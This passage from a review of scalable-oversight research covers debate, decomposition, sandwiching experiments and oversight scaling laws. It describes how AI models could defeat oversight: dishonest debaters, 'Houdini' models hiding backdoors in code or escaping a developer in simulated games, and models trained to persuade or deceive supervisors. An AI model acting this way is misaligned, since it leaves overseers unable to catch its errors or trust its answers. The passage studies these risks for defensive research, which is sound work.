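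Factored evaluation could, in principle, cover all 1,024 claims. But even if judges rejected only one sound step in 1,000, they would pass just 36% of good arguments of that size. They may also be unable to recognise the false step, since even the debaters may be unsure about that claim.

Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments could be as hard to judge by appearance as dishonest ones, because both could be long and fragile. Two honest arguments already contained around 30 claims each when less than half written out. To side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

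An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the opposite situation from the bookkeeper, because she can judge the whole argument but not its steps. Even as an expert, she can't tell which step is false, so obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition whoever uses it. Iterated amplification would have the same problem if a person's subquestions included some that the AI couldn't answer, because a tree of subquestions that gives the wrong answer could look just like one that gives the right answer.

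Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make its conclusion wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion is wrong only if at least 100 of them are false. If the conclusion is wrong, a random sample of 30 steps has at least a 96% chance of including a false one. If one false step is enough to make the conclusion wrong, and only one is false, the sample has only a 3% chance of including it.

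### Making the arguer find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, labels its probability too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. At the end, a human judges one very small claim, and the prover scores points if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's errors.

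Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to choose one and say how that estimate is wrong. The subclaim it chooses is probably true, in which case the estimate was only 10 percentage points off and the prover gets little reward. If the prover uses the same trick on the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The estimator never has to find the false subclaim, whereas in ordinary recursive debate it would lose if it couldn't.

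An honest prover can lose if her argument is fragile, because the estimator can defeat a long chain of reasoning by giving each step a slightly low probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if her argument is "stable". This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

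One example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which makes ρ equal to 4. But in a 20-step argument where every step is essential, ρ can be as high as 20, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 20% chance that the argument fails. This kind of debate therefore favours conclusions supported by many independent pieces of evidence over those that depend on a long chain of steps.

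When the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which means accepting more mistaken rejections so that fewer bad arguments pass. That may be the right choice, but it could leave people unable to approve many correct answers. An honest prover must also know the answers to her own subclaims, and the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level.

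This result about debate is mathematical, with no experiments on people. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which has since been fixed by changing the definition of stability. The proof assumes that the human judges the final small claim correctly. The method could spare a non-expert from searching a large argument for its flaw, but she would still need to know enough to judge whichever claim she finally receives.

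### Knowledge that does not come in steps

Some people doubt that expert knowledge divides into small claims at all. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients might suspect that the woman with the headache has something worse than migraine because she looks ill. The doctor may be right, but could struggle to list the signs that prompted the suspicion, and a layperson might not recognise them from the list.

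Barnes and Christiano made much the same point about physics. They thought experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience, without having an argument for them from simpler principles.

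Ought's judges faced this problem on a small scale. One review described a character's bad day at length: a racist patient, a driver whose truck belched smoke, and a stranger who spoiled the plot of her book. No single sentence revealed much about whether the critic liked the film, but the paragraph as a whole was positive. Indirect evidence like this contributed to half the cases in which the judges rejected a true claim.

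A reasonable reply is that people can often check an answer using a different method from the one that produced it. The doctor can't explain her hunch, but she can order a biopsy of the artery, and its result doesn't depend on her intuition. Mathematicians may find a proof by instinct and then write it out in steps that others can follow. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle mainly where no independent test exists, or where an argument in simple steps would be too long for anyone to check.

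Dividing work may also be less effective on complicated projects. If the parts of a design interact, the engineers have to keep explaining their parts to each other, because the best solution to a problem in one part may be a change to another. An engineer who sees only her own part might never think of that change. Some problems in human teams, such as rivalry or the time needed to train each new member, might matter less for copies of a single AI system, but even identical copies would have to pass each other a lot of context.

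This objection is stronger against dividing up the search for an answer than against dividing up the work of checking one. An inspector can check a bridge's welds against the drawings without knowing why the designer chose those welds. But she can't tell from the welds whether the bridge suits the river. Someone who understands the bridge as a whole, as the designer does, still has to judge that.

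### Steps that still need judgment

Even when a task divides into parts, some parts may need expert judgment. In the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, one subtask might be to judge the relevance of an experiment that researchers ran on a different model, which they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts could easily disagree, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods, including debate and iterated amplification, assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each subtask.

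They think decomposition still helps as long as each subtask is easier for people to judge correctly than the main task, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

Under a weakest-link rule, the subtasks would have to be much easier. Suppose reviewers judge whole arguments correctly 60% of the time, for good and bad arguments alike, so their discrimination score is 20 points. If they instead judge 20 steps and are right about each one 90% of the time, their score drops to 11 points, because they reject most good arguments. With five independent reviewers per step and a majority vote, the score would rise to 83 points. So decomposition could turn fairly good judgments of the steps into a very good judgment of the whole argument, but only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

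Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that reviewers' errors won't be independent. Human reviewers share biases, and so do AI agents built from the same model and training data. Many papers might also rely on the assumption that an AI agent cannot interfere with its own training. If a new agent learned to do so, the conclusions of all those papers could be wrong at once, even though each reviewer had judged her own paper reasonably given what she knew.

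Someone still has to combine such results into one estimate of the risk. An AI agent could make this easier by selecting a few key papers. But as Bowkis and colleagues note, the reviewers would then have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter most.

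## Reading-comprehension and question-answering results for assisted non-experts

In the experiments described so far, people who lacked the relevant knowledge gained little from subquestions or visible steps. In several others, people whose accuracy started not far above chance closed most of the gap with experts. These gains are the best evidence against the sceptic, but most come from conversation or debate, and only one from decomposition.

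One way to compare these results is by how much of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts each aid closed. If an aid raises non-experts' scores from 50% to 70% on a task where experts score 90%, it closes half the gap.

### Conversation with a model

Bowman and colleagues let participants ask the model anything. One group, who mostly lacked knowledge, answered the exam questions without searching the web. Those questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests. The other group, who lacked time, answered the five-minute reading questions from the QuALITY dataset. The model was a 2022 Anthropic assistant, which is very weak by today's standards.

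| Accuracy | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined answers, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap closed by individuals | 55% | 63% |

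Individuals using the model beat the model's own best result by about 10 percentage points on both tasks, so they can't simply have accepted its answers. On the reading task, combining four people's answers helped a great deal when they had the model, but only raised accuracy from 48.6% to 50.0% when they didn't.

The combined answers were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. So about 16 of the group's 22 mistakes were on questions where it seemed almost certain, as were about 11 of the 14 mistakes on the reading task. A supervisor who rechecked only the less confident answers would have missed most of the mistakes.

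The researchers excluded one of the five people in each group because that person did far better unaided than the others (84% compared with 57% on the exam questions, and 89% compared with 49% on the reading). This is reasonable in a test of non-experts, but it removed the only two participants who could already do the task well. The results therefore show that the aid helped non-experts, but not whether it helped competent people more.

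### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants in the exam group thought careful questioning had helped them. They asked the model for separate facts and definitions before asking about the whole question, or turned each answer option into its own true-or-false question and restarted the conversation before the next one. This is informal decomposition, so if it produced the gains, the experiment would be evidence for decomposition.

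Recchia and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found reason to doubt this explanation. On the exam questions, people averaged 4.5 turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and were less likely to be right if they had restarted the conversation. The same patterns appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

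These patterns suggest a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right on 65% of the rest, she scores 30% + 70% × 0.65 = 75.5%. If the model is also right on 65% of the questions she knows, it would score 65% alone, so she adds 10.5 points.

If the model improves to 95%, she scores 30% + 70% × 0.95 = 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the model alone. Her score has gone up by 21 points, although she is no better at judging the model's answers than before.

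The calculation assumes that she is always right when she thinks she knows the answer, and that the model is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. Under those assumptions, she corrects 30% of the model's mistakes regardless of its accuracy. The second assumption probably becomes less realistic as models improve, because the remaining mistakes will tend to be on questions that people also find hard. If she knows the answers to only 5% of the questions that the 95%-accurate model gets wrong, she raises its accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

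The strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Each question had four options, so if people guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, their unaided score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. Accepting the model's direct answers on the other 57% would have given them a score of about 76%, close to the 75.4% they scored with assistance.

But this doesn't prove that people used the strategy. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the same pattern would appear in the transcripts even if people had questioned the model skilfully and benefited from it. The difference of about one turn is also small. To find out, researchers would need to record each person's answer before she talks to the model, then see whether she corrects the model on questions she couldn't answer alone.

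The explanation is less convincing for the reading task, where Recchia and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and the number of turns in either the original experiment or the replication. Nobody could know in advance what happens in an unfamiliar story. Participants also said they checked the model without relying on prior knowledge, by asking it for a quotation that contained the answer or by searching the story for a distinctive term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun".

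The accuracy figures alone are inconclusive. People got almost half of the reading questions right without the model, so they must have found some answers by skimming. If they had found as many while also talking to the model, and accepted its answers on the rest, they would have scored between 72% and 77%, depending on which of the model's scores we use. This estimate is probably too high, because they had only five minutes to both skim and talk to the model.

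### Questions that people could not answer themselves

A fairer test of conversation would use questions that hardly anyone knows the answers to. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants discussed the questions with GPT-3.5, which was already dated when the results came out. They received advice based on strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful, such as asking for specific facts first. Half of them first read a model-written argument for each answer, in effect a one-turn debate.

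People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards, they were right 69% of the time if they hadn't read the two arguments and 73% if they had. The model alone was right 75% of the time, which was significantly better than the group without the arguments and about the same as the group with them. Neither group did better than it would have by always accepting the model's answer.

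Each person's four questions included exactly one that the model had answered incorrectly when asked directly. People got 72 of these 192 questions right (38%), and their overall score implies they got about 82% of the others right. The resulting discrimination score of about 20 points means that conversation gave people some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. They still lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by catching mistakes, because correct answers were three times as common.

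In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the person didn't need to catch anything. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. But looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong, or one that lies well.

In an exploratory analysis, people who had read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong. This is encouraging for debate, although the arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall.

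Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that when people were better than the AI system at a task, the two together usually outperformed either alone. When the AI system was better, which is when oversight will be needed most, the combination usually did worse than the AI system alone.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot see

The two strongest results for debate also use questions from QuALITY, but the judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the quotations they choose from the story. Software checks the quotations against the text.

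Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, who also took turns as judges. The researchers also ran a smaller number of sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

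Both experiments compared debate with a stricter form of consultancy than open consultancy. The experimenters assigned the consultant an answer that was wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 50%.

| Experiment | Judge unaided | With one consultant | With debate | Readers with the text | Gap closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
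| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% | 66% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% | Up to 97% |

The last figure is the most striking in this literature, but it is a little too high. The 89% ceiling comes from readers in an earlier study, but Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the true ceiling is probably higher. If it is 92.5%, as Michael and colleagues estimated for their own questions, debate closed 86% of the gap. The human test also had only 47 questions.

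Judges could not do well in these experiments just by trusting the model, because right and wrong answers had equal support. An accuracy of 88% therefore corresponds to a discrimination score of 76 points, compared with 20 points in the preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5. The judges' confidence also helped identify correct verdicts. In debates without questions from the judge, judges were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

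However, a language model that could read the story answered 92.5% of such questions correctly, so someone who simply accepted an honest model's answer would have done slightly better than the judges did with debate. Debate offers protection against a model that argues for the wrong answer, which is worth having only if that is a serious possibility, as it is in safety work.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any oversight method beat open consultancy. They report that Kenton and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 using weak language models as judges. Debate had no consistent overall advantage when the model could choose which answer to defend. It helped when the model's preferred answer was wrong and hurt when that answer was right.

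### What the opponent adds

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges improved by 18 points with one consultant and by another 10 with a debate. Most of the improvement therefore came from contact with someone who had read the story, and the rest came from having an opponent. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges also did 10 points better with human debaters than with a single human consultant.

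A debate opponent seems to help judges mainly by supplying evidence that the other side would leave out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single human consultant, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Missing evidence also accounted for most of the false claims that Ought's judges accepted.

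With GPT-4, debate was no better than consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 was bad at both roles. It quoted less than half as much of the story as the humans did, and it defended wrong answers so poorly that judges were right more often when it argued for a wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled judges 40% of the time. Judges' high accuracy in consultancy with GPT-4 might not last as models become better at deception.

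Some judges gained much more from debate than others. They all started near 50% accuracy, but with human debaters each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, compared with an average of 84% for all judges. Luck accounts for some of this gap, because the judges were ranked on the same debates used to measure their accuracy. Still, the gap suggests that people who are good at weighing arguments gain more from debate, even when they know no more about the subject than others do. The judges were mostly trained debaters, so less practised people might do worse.

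People's existing beliefs may also matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgments among both sceptics of the scientific consensus and people who accepted it, but the benefit was larger for those who accepted it. This difference only loosely resembles a benefit that depends on expertise. People who accept the consensus probably start out closer to the truth, but they can agree with scientists without being competent to judge a scientific claim.

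Debate has also failed to help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, according to the titles of two 2022 papers by Parrish and colleagues that Khan and colleagues cite. One paper tested single-turn debate and the other two-turn debate, and humans played the debaters in these studies too. Short debates may give an honest debater too little chance to expose a lie. Michael and colleagues found that judges of human debates had stopped after one round in a quarter of the cases they got wrong.

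But length can't be the whole explanation, because the language-model judges tested by Khan and colleagues did best after only one or two rounds. Another possibility is that debate helps most when the judge can't see the text. A judge who can search the passage has less to gain from someone else's quotations. Bowman and colleagues describe their five-minute limit as roughly parallel to Parrish and colleagues' set-up, which suggests that Parrish and colleagues' readers had limited time with the passage rather than no access to it.

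### What a verified quotation can supply

Suppose the question is why a ship's captain hid a map, and one debater quotes a line in which the captain admits to fearing a mutiny. The judge hasn't read the story, but she understands the line as well as anyone who has. Once the software confirms that the quotation is real, she only needs some assurance that nothing elsewhere in the story changes its meaning, which a good opponent can provide.

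The way researchers chose the questions makes help from debaters more likely to work. QuALITY questions count as hard if most people got them wrong after 45 seconds with the story but people with unlimited time answered them correctly. So they were hard only for people who hadn't read the story properly. Nobody needed special training to answer them, and debaters could often make up for the judge's lack of access to the story with a few sentences. On average, the human debates revealed 3.5% of the story.

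Most of the benefit to the judge seems to come from quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the arguments, a language-model judge became less accurate because debaters could lie more easily. As the researchers point out, without checked quotations a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right. The judge was more accurate with only the quotations than with both quotations and arguments.

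Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a surgeon should operate on a patient, and one quotes a textbook that says surgery is unsafe when a certain artery is involved. A bookkeeper judging the debate can confirm that the quotation is real, but she may be unable to tell whether the scan shows that the artery is involved, or whether the textbook's warning covers this operation. If the other debater quotes a different textbook, the bookkeeper may be unable to apply that passage either.

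Subquestions did not help in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, which was closer to the surgical case. For the participant who misapplied the hearsay exceptions, a quotation would have repeated text already on the screen.

Michael and colleagues say it's unclear how their results would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill. Khan and colleagues add that stronger models may know things they can't easily cite or that no tool can easily verify.

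### Supervising summaries of books without reading them

The only success that comes from decomposition is an older result from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, with feedback from people who had not read the books.

A simple program cuts a book into sections, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins several summaries, and the model summarises those, and so on until there is a single summary of the book. People supervise the model one piece at a time by writing a summary or choosing the better of two. They read a section of the book for the lowest level and the summaries from the level below for each higher level.

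This is close to the original proposal for iterated amplification, but it doesn't require someone qualified to divide the task, since cutting a book into consecutive sections takes no insight. The researchers estimate that collecting the same kind of data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The final summaries were sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of human-written ones. They often left out important details or failed to convey the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best human summary covers his upbringing, marriage and time in the Senate, while the trained model's best summary starts with him winning the presidency.

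The method makes omissions like this hard to catch. A supervisor can trace a doubtful fact in a summary down through the levels to the original passage. But if a low-level summary leaves out an important event, people working at the higher levels have no sign that it happened, whereas someone who had read the book would notice the omission at once.

The results don't show how much of the gap this method closed. Wu and colleagues compared the model's summaries with human ones, which measures how well the model learned, but they did not report how often people's judgments of the pieces agreed with those of someone who had read the book. The model also needed the decomposition as much as the people did, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, so some of the success may have come from giving the model an easier task.

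Any of the supervisors could have read a novel and judged a summary of it, but they lacked time, so decomposition mostly helped them supervise more text. That would matter a great deal for a body of text that nobody could read in a lifetime. It doesn't show that people can supervise summaries of material they wouldn't understand.

### How far conversation and debate count for decomposition

These experiments rule out a broad version of the sceptic's second premise, that aids to judgment help only people who are already competent. Judges who knew nothing about a story came close to the accuracy of people who had read it. The evidence is much less direct if the sceptic's claim is only about decomposition.

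The original proposal for debate resembles decomposition because the judge rules on only one small claim, but Khan and colleagues note that their own judges read the full debate. They also tried letting judges speak between rounds to point to a subproblem or question either debater. This was the part of their procedure most like decomposition, but accuracy was the same as when judges only read the transcript.

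Conversation is a little closer to task decomposition, since people can ask for one fact at a time. But on the exam questions, longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy, and in the preliminary experiment, people who had been taught to ask for separate facts still did no better than the model. On the timed reading task, the most useful request was for a quotation, which a person can ask for without splitting the question.

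Still, there is a reasonable argument by analogy for people who lack only time or access. If a short quotation can settle a question, a subquestion that leads someone to the right passage should help for the same reason. The book summaries fit this argument, and so does the 25-point improvement on long-text questions that Xu and colleagues found when they gave raters subtasks. Their raters did much worse with subtasks on graduate-level science questions, which also fits, because the argument doesn't extend to people who lack expertise.

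Even with factual questions, it is easy to build an aid that looks like decomposition but in practice has raters defer to the model. Shi and colleagues used subtasks with a set of questions about different cultures, but the model supplied its own answers to 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reading the model's answers.

A direct test of decomposition would hide the story from judges, as the debate experiments did, and give them subquestions answered with verified quotations, but no opposing debater. If they did about as well as judges who see a debate, the case for decomposition would be much stronger. If they did no better than judges with a single consultant, the extra 10 points in the debate experiments would be due to the opposing debater.

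## From experiments with available experts to tasks no person can judge

The experiments described so far had answer keys, so researchers could tell whether an aid worked. Nobody will have a key for tasks beyond human competence, so any conclusion about those tasks rests on the analogy that a layperson is to an expert as an expert is to a superhuman system. In today's sandwiching experiments, an expert checks the results. On tasks beyond human competence, the expert will be in the layperson's position, and nobody will be able to check the results.

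Both sides of the argument need this analogy. The sceptic uses it in premise 3 to argue that if subquestions didn't help lay freelancers with evidence law, they won't help lawyers with a superhuman legal analysis. Someone who cites the judges' success in debates about stories they couldn't see uses it to predict success on tasks no person can judge. Neither side can reject the analogy only for the results they dislike, unless they have a reason to think that successes and failures carry over differently.

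### Why failures may carry over better than successes

The experiments were easier than the real task in several ways. Researchers can run them only where someone already knows the answers. When Shi and colleagues looked for safety-relevant tasks, they reviewed more than 40 benchmarks and required answer keys that were at least 90% accurate and came from experts or careful curation. This requirement is sensible, but it rules out questions that experts disagree on or that nobody can answer.

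When a task has an answer key, people can also understand the right answer, because some expert has worked it out. The aid only has to help a layperson follow reasoning that a human has already managed, whereas a superhuman answer may depend on reasoning that no human has managed.

Researchers can even use the answer key to build the aid, as Ought did when it chose a rule for combining judgments. The supervisors of a superhuman system would have to choose such a rule without knowing which one worked.

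Finally, nobody had trained the models to persuade these particular judges. Khan and colleagues came closest, by selecting the most persuasive version of each argument. Long training on the approval of a fixed group of supervisors could make models much more persuasive to those supervisors.

So a success under these conditions is limited evidence about harder ones. But the experiments are still useful, because a failure despite all these advantages is stronger evidence that a method won't work on harder tasks. Suppose we think a method has a 30% chance of working on superhuman tasks. It has a 90% chance of passing a sandwiching test if it would work on those tasks, and a 50% chance if it wouldn't, because the test is easier. A pass then raises our estimate from 30% to 44%, while a failure lowers it to 8%.

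The reply works only if the test is easier in every way that matters. The experiment by Recchia and colleagues was harder in some ways, since experts considered most of the subquestions unhelpful and the participants were freelancers who spent about 20 minutes on each question. Future supervisors would probably be specialists with better subquestions and more time. If handicaps like these would make even a good method fail 40% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate only from 30% to about 26%. To make a failure informative, researchers should therefore give laypeople every advantage they can, including subquestions written by experts.

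### How oversight changes as the gap grows

A single sandwiching experiment measures oversight at only one capability gap between the supervisor and the model. To extrapolate, researchers need to know how oversight success changes as that gap grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this using AI models as both the overseer, which they call the Guard, and the model that tries to defeat oversight, which they call the Houdini.

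They gave each model Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for how well it played each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two are rated equally, and a 9% chance when Houdini is rated 400 points higher. To measure general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

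They proposed that skill at any game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't play at all, so small improvements in ability make no difference. Above it, skill rises in a straight line. Once a model plays perfectly, further ability adds nothing, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern. In the four oversight games, the slope of the line varied a great deal:

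| Game | What the Guard has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that the Houdini has added to a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
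| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The last column is about nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee an even stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, and both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability. If the Guard directly oversees a Houdini that is 800 points more able, it succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 400 points raises the success rate to 25%, and four steps of 200 raise it to 33%. Eight steps lower it to 27%, because there are more chances to fail. When Houdinis have the advantage at equal ability, extra steps don't help.

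The percentages in the table are for a total gap of 400 points with the best number of steps, and they fall further as the gap grows. The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, though it is much higher than the estimates for the other games.

These estimates are rough because they assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that a mistake at one step doesn't make later mistakes more likely. The Houdinis were also following instructions to deceive, and a model trained for deception might be better at it. The differences between games are more informative than the exact rates. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, while in Debate it helped only the judge. We therefore can't safely assume that a trend in one kind of oversight holds for another.

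None of the four games tested decomposition, and every overseer was a model. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often obvious to humans, so people might have done better than the Guards at that game. People also differ from low-rated models in more than skill. Shi and colleagues found that people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's (a correlation of 0.41) than two models' mistakes overlapped with each other (0.60). On 12.7% of all questions, panels of three unaided people were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

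The researchers found no reliable way to tell which answer to believe. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures for deciding when to use the human answer. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. So people may have something to add that a single scale of ability would miss, but that doesn't help much without a reliable way to identify the cases where they are right.

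If nested oversight worked, people would only have to supervise the weakest model in the chain. The gap in ability between people and that model would be fairly small, and sandwiching experiments can measure it. The rest of the oversight would depend on each model supervising the next one honestly and well.

### Asking each specialist about one field

Another way to deal with a gap is to give each part of a task to someone who can judge it. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama do this by asking specialists only about their own fields.

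Suppose an AI system gives each patient one of four diagnoses: heart, lung, nerve or digestive disease. No available doctor knows all four fields. For each patient, the hospital picks one of four specialists at random and asks whether the disease belongs to her field. If the heart specialist says yes, the hospital knows the right answer. If she says no, her reply is a complementary label, which rules out only heart disease.

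One such label may say very little about one diagnosis. If the AI chose the lungs and the heart specialist rules out the heart, the AI could still be right or wrong. But many labels together can show how accurate the AI is. When the AI is right, no correct label rules out its answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the three wrong answers, and the label rules out that answer one time in three. Let A be the AI's accuracy and q the share of labels that leave its answer standing. Then

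q = A + ⅔(1 − A), which gives A = 3q − 2

If 90% of the labels do not rule out the AI's answer, the AI's accuracy is about 70%. The hospital would need almost four complementary labels to estimate this accuracy as precisely as one full diagnosis would allow. With 16 possible answers and an AI that is right only 20% of the time, the hospital would need 71 labels.

The formula relies on several assumptions. The hospital has to choose the specialist at random, because sending every patient with chest pain to the heart specialist would make some wrong answers more likely to be ruled out than others. The true diagnosis must be among the four options, and the fields can't overlap. The specialists must also be right about their own fields. If 5% of the labels wrongly rule out the true diagnosis, the formula would estimate 61% accuracy for an AI that is right 70% of the time.

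The researchers generated the labels from existing answer keys instead of asking specialists, so they contained none of the mistakes a real doctor might make. On abstracts of medical papers, complementary labels put a model's accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 10.8% and 19.4% respectively, with wide margins of error. These results support the mathematics, but don't show how reliably real specialists can rule out answers.

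The method still needs experts, because the specialist in the right field has to recognise the disease when asked. The four specialists together could therefore diagnose every patient, though none of them could do so alone. That could be very useful for work that spans many fields, but it doesn't help with a disease that no specialist would recognise. Also, although the hospital learns the AI's error rate, it often doesn't learn which patients the AI was wrong about.

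Yin and colleagues suggest a similar approach to debugging, in which each engineer says whether a fault comes from her part of a product. This would work for many faults, but two parts can each do exactly what their engineers intended and still fail together. Every engineer might then rule out her own part in good faith.

### Breaking up what a person wants

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses decomposition before the AI does the work. Someone who wants a website might type only "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" because she lacks the knowledge or patience to specify everything. The system divides her request into a tree of topics and asks a few simple questions about each one. She chooses or ranks options, or says that she doesn't care or doesn't know. The system updates the tree after each topic, then writes a detailed requirements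 document for a developer.

The researchers tested this on 37 websites, mostly with simulated users. For each site, a language model wrote a document describing what the site offered, which was treated as what the user wanted. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played a non-expert with those wishes. On a separate set of questions, it agreed with people's answers 68% of the time, not far below the 72% agreement between people. One real non-expert also used the system on ten cases.

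The researchers describe this as a sandwiching experiment, but for the main scores, a language model replaced the expert and counted how many of the intended requirements appeared in the final document. Three models mostly agreed with each other when scoring, and human annotators considered only 0.5% of the requirements unreasonable. Neither check shows that experts would have given the documents the same scores.

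| Share of requirements met | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The tree did best with every model. But the 54% improvement reported in the abstract is over Gemini's ordinary conversation, which did worse than asking no questions. Compared with asking no questions, the tree improved Gemini's results by 19% and Claude's by only about 4%. The abstract also calls the documents expert-level, but the researchers didn't compare them with documents written by experts, and even the best average left a third of the requirements unmet.

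In one of the cases with the real user, the model supplied most of the technical judgment. The website was a tool for monitoring how fast other sites load. When the system asked how sensitive the alerts should be and how to define "slow", the user chose the recommended option both times. She expressed her own preference only about which countries to cover. The final document left out two features of the intended site, access for other programs and a command-line tool, which a non-expert might never think to ask for.

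That may be fine for a website, because the user is the authority on what she wants, such as worldwide coverage. Good questions can help her work out wishes that are vague or incomplete, but her answers don't have to match any separate fact. The bookkeeper, however, is judging a legal answer, and dividing up her preferences, however carefully, can't show whether the rules of evidence allow the jury to hear about the repair.

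Many tasks involve both. A user can decide that customers should log in with a password, but whether the login is secure doesn't depend on her preferences. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully study supervision of the code itself, and say the method isn't intended for safety-critical work. The method removes whatever need there was for expertise in saying what one wants, but a person or machine able to test the finished website must still judge whether it works as described.

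### Letting a machine check every step

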